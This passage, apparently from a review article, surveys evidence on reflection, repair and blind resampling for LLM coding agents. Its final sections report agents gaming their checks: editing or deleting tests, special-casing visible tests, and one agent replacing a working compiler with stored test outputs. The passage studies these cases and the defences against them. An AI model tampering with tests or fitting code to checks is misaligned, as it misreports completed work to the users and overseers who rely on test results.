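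For GPT-4 on APPS, a set of programming puzzles and competition problems, the benefit of repair depended on how the system divided its budget between drafts and repairs. Ten drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh drafts, while two drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh drafts. Olausson and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since more initial drafts make it more likely that at least one is close to a correct program. The best settings beat the baseline by up to 8% for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on the same benchmark. Counting tokens instead of programs gave similar overall results.

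Both methods used the full set of scoring tests, so the oracle inflated both pass rates and its effect largely cancels out of the ratio. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards repair, because the error message can include an input on which the program failed. The model can then fit its repair to that particular test, whereas it writes a fresh draft without seeing the message.

A small follow-up shows that a better diagnosis can greatly improve repair. Sixteen programmers explained the errors in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, with two explanations per program. Repairs succeeded 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations. On competition-level problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The failed programs and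 the repair model were the same, so the difference comes from the explanations. But the programmers brought in outside knowledge that a model reflecting on its own work doesn't have.

Newer results are mixed. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on short Python functions and found that repair compares better with resampling as models become more capable. Up to four rounds of repair raised scores by 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP. Several features of the setup make those raw gains hard to interpret:

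- The scoring tests also supplied the feedback.
- The model saw no tests before its first attempt, so an error message could tell it what an ambiguous task required as well as what was wrong with its code.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest HumanEval gain partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with extracting the code from its first answer, which lowered its starting score.

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared agents with repeated independent attempts on harder algorithmic problems, using 216 from the competition site Codeforces. Independent attempts solved more problems across models and difficulty levels, whether the two were matched on cost or on number of model calls. Prompt caching, which makes long agent conversations cheaper, did not close the gap.

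These findings may be compatible. A short function often fails because of a local slip or a misread requirement, and an error message can help the agent find either. A competition problem often needs a different algorithm, which an agent may never find if it keeps working on its first idea. This is a guess, since no study here varied the kind of error while keeping everything else fixed. In a real repository, an agent may spend most of its effort finding the relevant code, and a fresh attempt has to repeat that work.

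### When an oracle loop is a fair test

Using tests to stop a loop is reasonable if the user has a comparable signal and different tests score the result. Programmers often do have tests, and an agent that ignored them would be badly designed. Huang and colleagues themselves accept code execution as legitimate external feedback. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets a similar rule for hidden tests, allowing their diagnostics into the loop only when the deployed system has an equivalent source of feedback.

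Few of the experiments described so far meet both conditions:

| Experiment | What stopped the loop | Would a user have it? | Separate scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debugging, TransCoder | Ten tests | Yes, the original program can generate them | No |
| Self-Debugging, MBPP | One test | Often | Yes, two other tests |
| CRITIC, oracle condition | The scoring metric | No | No |
| Reflexion, HotpotQA | The answer key | No | No |
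| Huang and colleagues, oracle condition | The answer key | No | No |
| Olausson and colleagues | The full test suite | Sometimes | No |
| Arimbur | The benchmark's tests | Sometimes | No |
| Stroebl and colleagues, HumanEval | The original tests | Sometimes | Yes, the extended suite |

Only Self-Debugging on MBPP and the resampling study by Stroebl and colleagues pass, and the second involves no reflection. The other studies can still be informative. Olausson and colleagues gave both methods the same oracle, so their ratios provide some evidence about repair even though their pass rates overstate what a user would get. The weakest evidence comes from comparing a first answer with an oracle loop, because the loop has both the answer key and extra attempts.

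### Whether current models can do without the verdict

Unaided revision no longer reliably makes answers worse, but for strong reasoning models it still achieves little on most tasks.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how much the verdict contributes, with 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and mathematics. Another model marks each answer against a checklist of about ten items. With no guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 points over five turns, to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell by 0.1 points. Changes among the proprietary reasoning models ranged from −0.8 to +2.6 points. When the next prompt listed the checklist items that the answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose by almost 80 points, to 98.4%.

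These models could evidently make the corrections once they were given a list of what was missing. However, the guided condition was an oracle, like a user who knows exactly what a good answer needs and points out every omission. It supplied detailed feedback as well as a verdict, so we can't tell from it how much the verdict alone would have helped.

In the 2026 experiments by Stav and colleagues, Google's Gemini Pro models were the strongest tested, and they improved slightly with revision on every benchmark. Accuracy rose from 97% to 100% on Boolean satisfiability and by 1.1 to 1.4 points on the two parts of a broad reasoning benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, revision fixed 10.6% of all answers but broke 9.3%, so the many changes were barely targeted at the answers that needed them. The study had no resampling condition either, so even these gains may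 partly reflect a second attempt.

Zhang's results for open-weight models vary much more by task. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. On Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, it lowered accuracy in 9 of 26, and one model gained almost 28 points. In a separate experiment on BoolQ, all five wordings of the revision prompt lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it the least.

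The gains may be small because reasoning models already check their work before answering, which is the reason *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives for finding only marginal improvements from further correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 recovered well from errors inserted into its reasoning, while the other models lost accuracy. This is some evidence that the ability is real, but inserted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own because they may conflict with what the model would otherwise have written. A model's own mistake often comes from incorrect information that it still relies on when it checks.

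If the difficulty is knowing when to revise, a partial substitute for the verifier's verdict might help. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the classifier chose. On Corr2Cause, a classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B kept accuracy at 56.1%, whereas always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, and the classifiers need labelled training examples.

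Newer frontier models may check themselves better than the models used in most of these experiments, but an external check is still the safer default until someone shows that they do.

### The comparisons a fair evaluation needs

To credit a gain to reflection, an evaluation has to add the parts of the loop one at a time:

| Condition | What the next attempt sees | Difference from the row above |
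|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | No next attempt | – |
| Blind resampling | The task only | Effect of the verdict and extra attempts |
| Repair with a bare verdict | The failed draft and the fact that it failed | Effect of seeing the draft and knowing that it failed |
| Repair with feedback | The test output or tool result as well | Effect of the feedback |
| Full loop | A written reflection as well | Effect of the reflection |

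All the rows with retries need the same verifier, stopping rule and budget. Self-Debugging lacked the blind-resampling row. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) also includes a placebo condition, which separates the effect of seeing the failed program from the effect of the diagnosis. *AhaPro* (2026) makes a similar comparison within a single line of reasoning by restarting from the same point with and without the earlier reasoning in view.

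Two conditions outside this sequence are also useful. Revising every answer without a verifier shows whether the model can judge its own work. A run with an oracle verifier gives an upper bound on how much a better verifier could improve results, and is useful as long as the report labels it as one.

The budget should be measured in tokens or money, because a repair prompt includes the old draft and the feedback, and one "round" can include several model calls. The single attempt also needs a prompt that states every requirement. Huang and colleagues re-examined an earlier task in which a model had to write text containing a list of concepts. The original prompt did not clearly tell the model to include all of them, but the feedback step pointed out any that were missing. Adding that requirement to the first prompt produced better results than the published self-correction method, and applying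 self-correction after the improved prompt made the output worse.

Held-out tests should score only the answer the loop finally submits. Counting a task as solved because any attempt was correct assumes a perfect verifier. When Iyengar looked at thousands of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each MATH problem, at least one sample was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

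A builder can run the least demanding part of this comparison before writing any reflection prompt. Iyengar's method starts with a pilot on tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task. The pilot measures how often the model succeeds on each task and how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers. These rates are enough to estimate how well blind resampling will do at a given budget. In every setting tested, plans based on such pilots came within 0.8 points of the best allocation on tasks outside the pilot. The resampling estimate, rather than the success rate of a single attempt, is the baseline that reflection has to beat.

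The comparison also needs enough failed first drafts. All conditions should start from the same drafts, and only the tasks where those drafts fail can show a difference between ways of retrying. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, the 164 tasks of HumanEval+ left only 32 to 75 failures per setting, too few to detect the differences of interest. A strong model will fail even fewer tasks on an easy benchmark, so the benchmark has to be hard enough for the model to fail often.

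## Testing whether the feedback and the reflection add anything

If two loops use the same verifier and allow the same number of attempts, any difference in their results must come from what the model sees before it retries. Two 2026 studies of small code models measured this effect with a method borrowed from drug trials. In both, the smallest models did worse when they saw their failed program than when they started afresh, and real test output at best offset this loss.

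### How the placebo works

Suppose the faulty median function goes back into the prompt with the message "expected 2.5, got 3". This prompt differs from the one for a fresh attempt in three ways. It contains a failed program, it is longer and asks for a correction, and it includes a fact about how the program failed. If the next attempt goes better or worse, any of these differences could be the reason.

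A placebo gives the model another attempt with the failed function still in the prompt, but replaces the feedback with a generic instruction that would suit any program, such as "make sure the function meets every requirement". The difference in results between the real feedback and the placebo shows the effect of the information in the feedback, and the difference between the placebo and blind resampling shows the effect of keeping the failed function in the prompt.

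The placebo never matches real feedback exactly, because a real test failure contains numbers and names that a generic sentence can't include without becoming informative. Beating the placebo is also not enough for a builder, because feedback that does so still wastes an attempt if a fresh draft would have done better.

### Test results that only undo the harm

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested two Qwen2.5-Coder models and one DeepSeek-Coder model, each with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which extend the tests of HumanEval and MBPP. İşcan sampled 290 task-model pairs in which all eight earlier drafts had failed the visible tests. Each condition then allowed four new attempts per pair. A pair counted as solved if any of the four programs passed both the visible tests and a second set that never appeared in a prompt.

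| What the model saw besides the task | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| An instruction to correct its failed solution | 23 |
| The instruction and the failed code | 8 |
| The instruction, the failed code and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| The instruction, the failed code and real test failures | 26 |
| Real test failures only | 15 |

The real test failures were up to six visible tests that the code had failed. The next table compares conditions on the same pairs.

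| Comparison | Solved only by the first | Solved only by the second | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling vs failed code | 25 | 7 | +6.2 (2.5 to 10.0) |
| Code and test failures vs failed code | 21 | 3 | +6.2 (3.1 to 9.6) |
| Code and test failures vs placebo | 22 | 7 | +5.2 (1.7 to 8.8) |
| Code and test failures vs blind resampling | 20 | 20 | 0.0 (−4.4 to 4.4) |

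Adding the failed code to the prompt cut the number of solved pairs from 23 to 8, while the instruction alone made little difference. The code also made the prompt about three times as long, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the code from that of the added length. Adding real test failures raised the total to 26, the same as blind resampling. Someone who compared this result only with the 8 pairs solved with the failed code would have concluded that feedback tripled the success rate.

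The advantage over the placebo is less secure than its interval makes it look. On 60 further pairs, repair with the placebo solved two more than repair with real test failures. İşcan also tested 69 pairs whose best draft already passed at least a third of the visible tests, because repair had looked strongest there in the first data. Repair with real failures solved only one more of these pairs than repair with the placebo, and six more than blind resampling (8.7 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 18.5).

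Drafts that nearly work may still be worth repairing. In the original sample, when a draft passed at least a third of the visible tests, showing the model the code and its test failures solved 10 more pairs than blind resampling. When the draft passed none, it solved 8 fewer. İşcan found this split after seeing the results, and the follow-up did not clearly confirm it, but it would be easy to try a harness that keeps a draft only if it passes some tests.

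### Blind resampling against the whole loop

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* also includes written reflection. It tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 378 tasks of MBPP+. Every condition started from the same first drafts and allowed up to eight retries on the ones that failed. The same tests decided when to stop retrying and scored the result, so every condition had the same oracle. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

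| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong (placebo) | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and reflection | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Each score has a 95% interval of about 4 to 5 points either way, but comparisons on the same tasks are more precise. The placebo did 6.1 points worse than blind resampling at 1.5B (p = 0.006) and 6.9 points worse at 3B (p < 0.001). At 7B the gap was 1.9 points, which could be chance. For the smallest model, using test output scored 12.2 points higher than a single draft but 6.1 points lower than blind resampling, so whether test output appears to help depends on the baseline.

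Reflection scored higher than blind resampling only at 7B, and the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance. Reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling at 7B and 5.5 times as many at 1.5B.

The paper concludes that the content of the test output added nothing measurable, which may be slightly too strong. The three models scored 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher with test output than with the placebo. The difference was 1.6 to 2.4 points in three replications, one with uncompressed weights and two with DeepSeek-Coder models. None of these differences is significant alone, but none is negative. They fit a real benefit of a point or two at least as well as no benefit.

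The paper attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it. Depending on the model and condition, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model could see the failed program, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect, and the data rule out one larger than about 3.5 points, so extra code in general was not the problem. Reflection reduced the copying somewhat, which may be why it did best at 3B and 7B among the conditions that showed the failed program.

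Anchoring seems to do less harm as first drafts improve. Across six model configurations, the correlation between first-draft accuracy and the size of the penalty was 0.96, with better models losing less. This is partly because a weaker model has more failed drafts on which to lose points. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B lost 13.8 points and Qwen 3B lost 6.9, but both lost about 17% as a share of the tasks their first drafts had failed. The two largest models lost 11% and 7% by that measure, so the evidence that the penalty shrinks comes mainly from them.

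### Why small agents repeat a call that just failed

Anchoring affects tool calls too. An agent's harness normally keeps a failed call and its error message in the transcript, on the assumption that the model will read the error and try something else. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how this record changes the probability that a model repeats the call, using six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

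Language models are good at continuing patterns in their context. When a model calls the same tool again after a failed call, the new call starts with the same words, which makes the model more likely to finish it the same way. The error message has to outweigh this tendency to copy.

To separate the two effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." Let $a$ be the failed call, $C$ the transcript before it, $e$ the error message, $n$ the neutral reply and $\pi$ the model's probability. Then

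$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C,a,e)}{\pi(a \mid C)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C,a,n)}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C,a,e)}{\pi(a \mid C,a,n)}}_{\text{error message}}$$

If the error message worked as intended, the total would be negative. On a set of simulated office tools, it averaged +17.4, or roughly a 2.8-fold increase in probability for each token of the call. Copying contributed 14.5 of this and the error message 2.8. The error message may have raised the total because it names the tool and its arguments again. With real Python errors on a program-repair task, the error message lowered the total slightly, but copying had a far larger effect.

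The probability of the correct call also rose, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but it rose much less. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and zero for two of the others.

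Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 tasks with different versions of the harness:

| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
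| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Kept everything but blocked the model from generating the same text | 42% | 8% |
| Replaced the call and blocked the text | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failed step is close to blind resampling, but here it caused by far the most repetition. This agent always chose the most likely token, so the same transcript produced the same call. Both placebo studies sampled their retries with some randomness. A harness that discards failed attempts has to do the same or change the prompt.

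Stopping the repetition did not help the agent solve more tasks. In one run, the agent had to write a converted distance to a file and made the same invalid call five times. When that text was blocked, it made the same call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. With the instruction not to repeat calls, the agent solved four more tasks, but the instruction's effect on repetition was uncertain, so it may have helped for another reason. With only 24 tasks and one very small model, the success rates are weak evidence of which harness is best.

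### Repairing repositories without running the code

For stronger agents, the closest evidence comes from removing code execution. *To Run or Not to Run* tested three agents on 200 SWE-bench issues, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from the smaller SWE-bench Lite. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, they were instructed not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing.

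| Agent and model | Solved without execution | Solved with free execution | Tokens saved without execution | Tasks where code changed after a test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 56–62% | 67.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 73.5% | 74.0% | 1–14% | 31.0% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.0% | 10.0% | 26–68% | 45.6% |

Across Claude Code and Codex, free execution turned 21 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The net gain is 1.25 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.7 to +4.2 if we treat the runs as independent, so a benefit of a few points is still possible. A formal test established equivalence in only one of six comparisons. Claude Code also sometimes ignored the instruction and got an average of about 0.4 usable test results per task. On the 100 Verified issues, Claude Code solved 63 when the harness blocked test commands outright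 and 67 when it could run them.

Claude Code changed its code after a test run in two thirds of tasks and Codex in under a third, but neither gained much from execution. One reason is that both usually found the right file by reading. On issues they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition. Between 54% and 66% of attempts involved only one edit, so there was often no later repair for a test to guide.

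Another reason is false passes, where an agent's own tests pass on an issue it fails to resolve. Claude Code's own tests passed at least once in 81% of the issues that it failed in both conditions and tested after editing. For Codex, the figure was 100%.

Strong models may also work out through reasoning some of what running the code would show. Codex used the highest reasoning setting and about 470,000 tokens per task without running anything, seven times as many as Claude Code. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-6.1 Sol located almost every fault in short programs from the source alone. Familiarity with well-known open-source projects could help too. The two conditions usually produced different patches, so the models were probably not just recalling memorised fixes, but they could still have known the projects well.

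The weakest agent, OpenCode, solved 14 Lite and 17 Verified issues when its instructions allowed one test run, but only 6 and 14 with free execution. With free execution, it submitted no patch on nearly half of the issues. The paper attributes the drop in solved issues to test output filling the model's 65,000-token context.

This experiment removed the verdict and the feedback together, and it had no placebo or blind resampling. It suggests their combined effect was small for these agents on these issues, but a useful verdict and harmful feedback could also have cancelled out. A passing run may still be worthwhile when it doesn't change the patch, because it gives the user some evidence that the code works.

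### Training a model to reflect

Prompted reflections may be weak because the model never learned which ones help. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to write better reflections. When a model fails a task, it writes a reflection and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning rewards the tokens of the reflection but not those of the answer. The verifier only has to return pass or fail.

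The experiments used two tasks. In one, the model had to choose a function to call and fill in its arguments. In the other, Countdown, it had to combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows accuracy averaged over the trained models.

| Task | First try, untrained | Second try, untrained | First try, trained | Second try, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, 4 models | 52.9% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
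| Countdown, 6 models | 14.6% | 19.4% | 26.9% | 35.5% |

Training raised second-try accuracy by 9.0 points on function calling and 16.0 on Countdown, but it also raised first-try accuracy by 7.8 and 12.3 points, before the model had written any reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general. That improvement is mostly a benefit of training rather than of reflecting during the task.

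After training, the gain from a second try grew from 3.5 to 4.7 points on function calling and from 4.8 to 8.6 on Countdown. But a blind second try would probably have improved too, since the trained models were better at the task. No condition retried without a reflection, so we can't tell how much the reflections contributed. The function-calling verifier was also an oracle that compared each call with the reference answer, whereas Countdown's verifier only had to evaluate the equation, which any user could do.

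In *ReGRPO*, Zhang and Shou (2026) gave reflection a fixed structure. They slightly altered correct calls to image and document tools, for instance by cropping the wrong part of a picture, and ran the altered calls to get real failures. GPT-4o then described each failure in three fields: the type of error, the evidence for it and a plan to fix it. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to write these fields and the corrected call, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for long reflections.

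| Training | Answer accuracy on GTA | Answer accuracy on GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.9% | 17.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on actions only | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with free-form reflection | 65.3% | 21.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with structured reflection | 67.7% | 23.4% |
| The same, with an additional verifier reward | 68.5% | 24.0% |

The additional reward for a correct plan, a correct answer and properly cited evidence improved the score by less than a point. Zhang and Shou call the version without this reward verifier-free, but that version still rewards successful execution, so the model learned from an external signal in both versions.

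Structured reflection beat training on actions alone by 3.2 points on GTA and 4.4 on GAIA. Some of that gain may come from the data, because the actions-only model was not trained on the examples of failures and corrections. Structured reflection also beat free-form reflection, by 2.3 points on GTA and 2.0 on GAIA, and this comparison is cleaner because both models were trained on those examples. Requiring the model to cite evidence may prevent some of the vague or mistaken diagnoses that make prompted reflections unhelpful.

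After training, the agent reflects only when a tool returns an error or nothing, or when it is less confident in a call than its average during the task. Zhang and Shou did not test an agent that retried at the same moments without writing a reflection. The two training studies make it plausible that models can learn to reflect usefully, but neither shows that reflecting helps a trained model more than trying again without a reflection.

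### What carries over to frontier agents

The largest model in the placebo studies has 7 billion parameters, and the largest in the tool-call study has 1.7 billion. Within each model family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the larger model was less likely to repeat a failed call. A line through the results for the six models suggests that the effect disappears at 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan rightly advises against relying on this estimate. The harm from seeing a failed attempt is probably smaller in frontier models, but we shouldn't assume that it is zero.

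The finding that test output adds almost nothing probably doesn't carry over to larger models, which evidently can use good feedback. In the experiments described earlier, GPT-4 repaired more code when it saw test output or a programmer's explanation of the error, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 resolved more issues when it could inspect individual function calls. None of these comparisons shows that repair works better than a fresh attempt, but repair may still have an advantage on repository tasks, where a fresh attempt has to find the relevant code again.

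None of the studies discussed here ran the experiment that would settle whether feedback and reflection add anything for frontier agents. That experiment would start with failed patches from repository tasks and compare the conditions set out earlier for a fair evaluation, from blind resampling to the full loop, using equal compute and adding a placebo-output condition. Reflexion and ExecCritic came closest, but Reflexion tested its own components on only 50 problems, and ExecCritic didn't give its repair agent the same compute for extra attempts.

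A placebo is also harder to arrange for an agent with a shell, because the agent can run the tests itself and see the real result. The harness would have to control every test run during the retry. That makes the setup less like ordinary use, so it would be useful to add a version in which the agent can run code freely.

The number of tasks is probably the largest obstacle. Suppose 10% of failed patches are fixed with real test output but not with the placebo, and 5% are fixed with the placebo but not with real output. An experiment needs about 470 failed patches to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent solves 80% of tasks on its first attempt, getting that many failures takes roughly 2,350 tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Collecting several failed patches per task would help, though less than collecting the same number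 from different tasks, because failures on the same task tend to be similar.

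## What happens to the task when the check can be gamed

A loop that passes its check more often helps the user only if a pass means the task is done. Many of the false passes described so far came from honest mistakes, such as an agent misreading an issue and writing a test with the same misreading. An agent can also pass in a way that has little to do with the task, and the user can't tell such a pass from a real one by the test report alone.

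### Three ways a pass can be wrong

When a wrong solution passes, usually one of three things has happened:

- The solution is honest but incomplete. The agent tried to do the task, and the tests don't reach the part it missed. The Django patch that fixed the editing page but not the viewing page is an example.
- The code fits the visible tests instead of the task, like the median function with a special case for `[4, 1, 3, 2]`.
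- The agent has interfered with the test, for instance by deleting it, weakening it or changing how it reports its result.

Fitted code and interference are both ways to game the check, but they need different defences. Making the test files read-only stops an agent from editing them but does not prevent fitted code. Held-out tests catch fitted code, but interference can defeat them if they run in an environment the agent has altered.

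Incomplete solutions and code fitted to the check can be hard to tell apart, because the difference depends partly on why the agent wrote what it did. Sometimes there is direct evidence of the reason. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code. These models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked, so misunderstanding can't explain those cases. Most benchmarks, however, record only whether the result was wrong.

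### Why repeating until a pass selects for all three

As with blind resampling, the less likely an agent is to solve a task, the larger the share of its passes that are wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct and a 3% chance of being wrong but passing the check. If the agent can try 20 times and stops at the first pass, it delivers a wrong solution 38% of the time and a correct one 26% of the time, and it reports success in both cases.

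The loop discards honest failures and keeps anything that passes, whether the solution is incomplete, fitted to the tests or the product of interference.

This arithmetic holds only if the chance of a wrong pass stays the same across attempts, and in practice it may well rise. Detailed feedback includes the failing input and the expected output, which is all an agent needs to write a special case for that test. An agent may also have only shortcuts left to try once its legitimate approaches have failed.

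Some harnesses also keep several candidates and build on the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning on test results selects even more strongly, because it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever produced a pass.

### Programs that pass feature by feature

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. Agents had to work from written specifications to build 30 systems, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The reference implementations run from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

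Each visible test checks a single feature, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might use all three in one query. The specification says that users will combine features, and the reference implementation passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

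where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Agents almost always came close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores.

The gap was larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. Zhao and colleagues put the worst-case gap at 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But size predicts the gap only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

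Giving the agents more steps did not remove the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. In one run on the C compiler task, for example, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler at an early step that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version contained no compiler. It recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure ranked candidates by visible score, so it chose the later version.

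Ordinary incompetence can also produce a positive gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they interpret any such gap as gaming. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly in 90% of the situations that arise in combined queries. If the errors are independent, a query that uses three features will work only 73% of the time, even without gaming. The reference implementation shows that passing both sets is possible, but not that an agent that fails the harder set has cheated.

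Several of the benchmark's results suggest that incompetence is the main cause. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if the held-out tests mostly measure the skill of building a coherent program. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, features worked separately but not together, or the program missed edge cases. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues don't regard that failure as deliberate.

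Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work on that task once tests checked it. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that the combinations were too difficult for the agent.

The gap is best read as a measure of wrong passes of every kind. It still matters to a user, who gets a broken database whether or not the agent gamed the check. But a builder can't use it to tell how much of the problem is gaming. Held-out tests may not be the best tool for that anyway, since Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that they added very little to a model judge.

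### Tests that contradict the request

Tasks that no honest solution can pass separate gaming from lack of skill more cleanly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes such tasks by altering the tests in existing benchmarks. One version changes a single expected value, so that a test might require 3 where the written task implies 2. The other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so that no ordinary program can pass both.

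The benchmark includes both versions of 103 hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repository issues from SWE-bench Verified. For the repository issues, it excludes any altered tests that passed with the real fix or with unchanged code. The standard prompt told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A pass shows that the agent broke at least one of these instructions, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

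The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the competition problems with one altered value. Across all the models tested, the average pass rate on repository tasks with contradictory tests was 38%.

On the contradictory repository tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised particular tests, returned different answers to the same call or distorted the comparison between the result and the expected value.

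Small changes to the set-up had large effects. The table gives the share of impossible tasks passed, all with contradictory tests.

| Tasks | Set-up | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Repository | Looser prompt | 66% | – | 55% |
| Repository | Strict prompt, and the agent can end the run | 9% | 12% | Much smaller effect |
| Competition | Loose prompts | Over 85% | Over 85% | – |
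| Competition | Strict prompt | 1% | 33% | – |

On the competition problems, one loose prompt asked the agent to pass all the tests and another omitted that request. Both prompts forbade editing the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time with either one, so removing the request was not enough to prevent cheating. The strict prompt added instructions for handling a faulty test. On the unaltered problems, the choice of prompt made no significant difference to performance.

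Being able to end the run mattered most on repository tasks. The strict prompt already told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, but the harness kept returning the failure and asking for another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. Without such an exit, a loop repeatedly pressures the agent to cheat whenever a correct solution fails a faulty test. Adding the exit did fairly little harm on ordinary tasks.

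Repeated attempts also increased gaming directly. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary repository tasks and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones.

Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored ordinary performance and worked well for Opus 4.1, which gamed the tests mainly by editing them. It did not stop agents from writing special cases or using the other tricks.

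These percentages don't show how often agents game their checks in everyday work, where an honest pass is usually possible. Some passes may also be honest mistakes. A GitHub issue often leaves details open, so an agent might take an altered value for a genuine requirement. This may partly explain why GPT-5 passed more tasks with one altered value than with contradictory tests, although contradictory tests are also harder to satisfy by any means. In a few cases, agents cited backward compatibility as their reason for following the altered test, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

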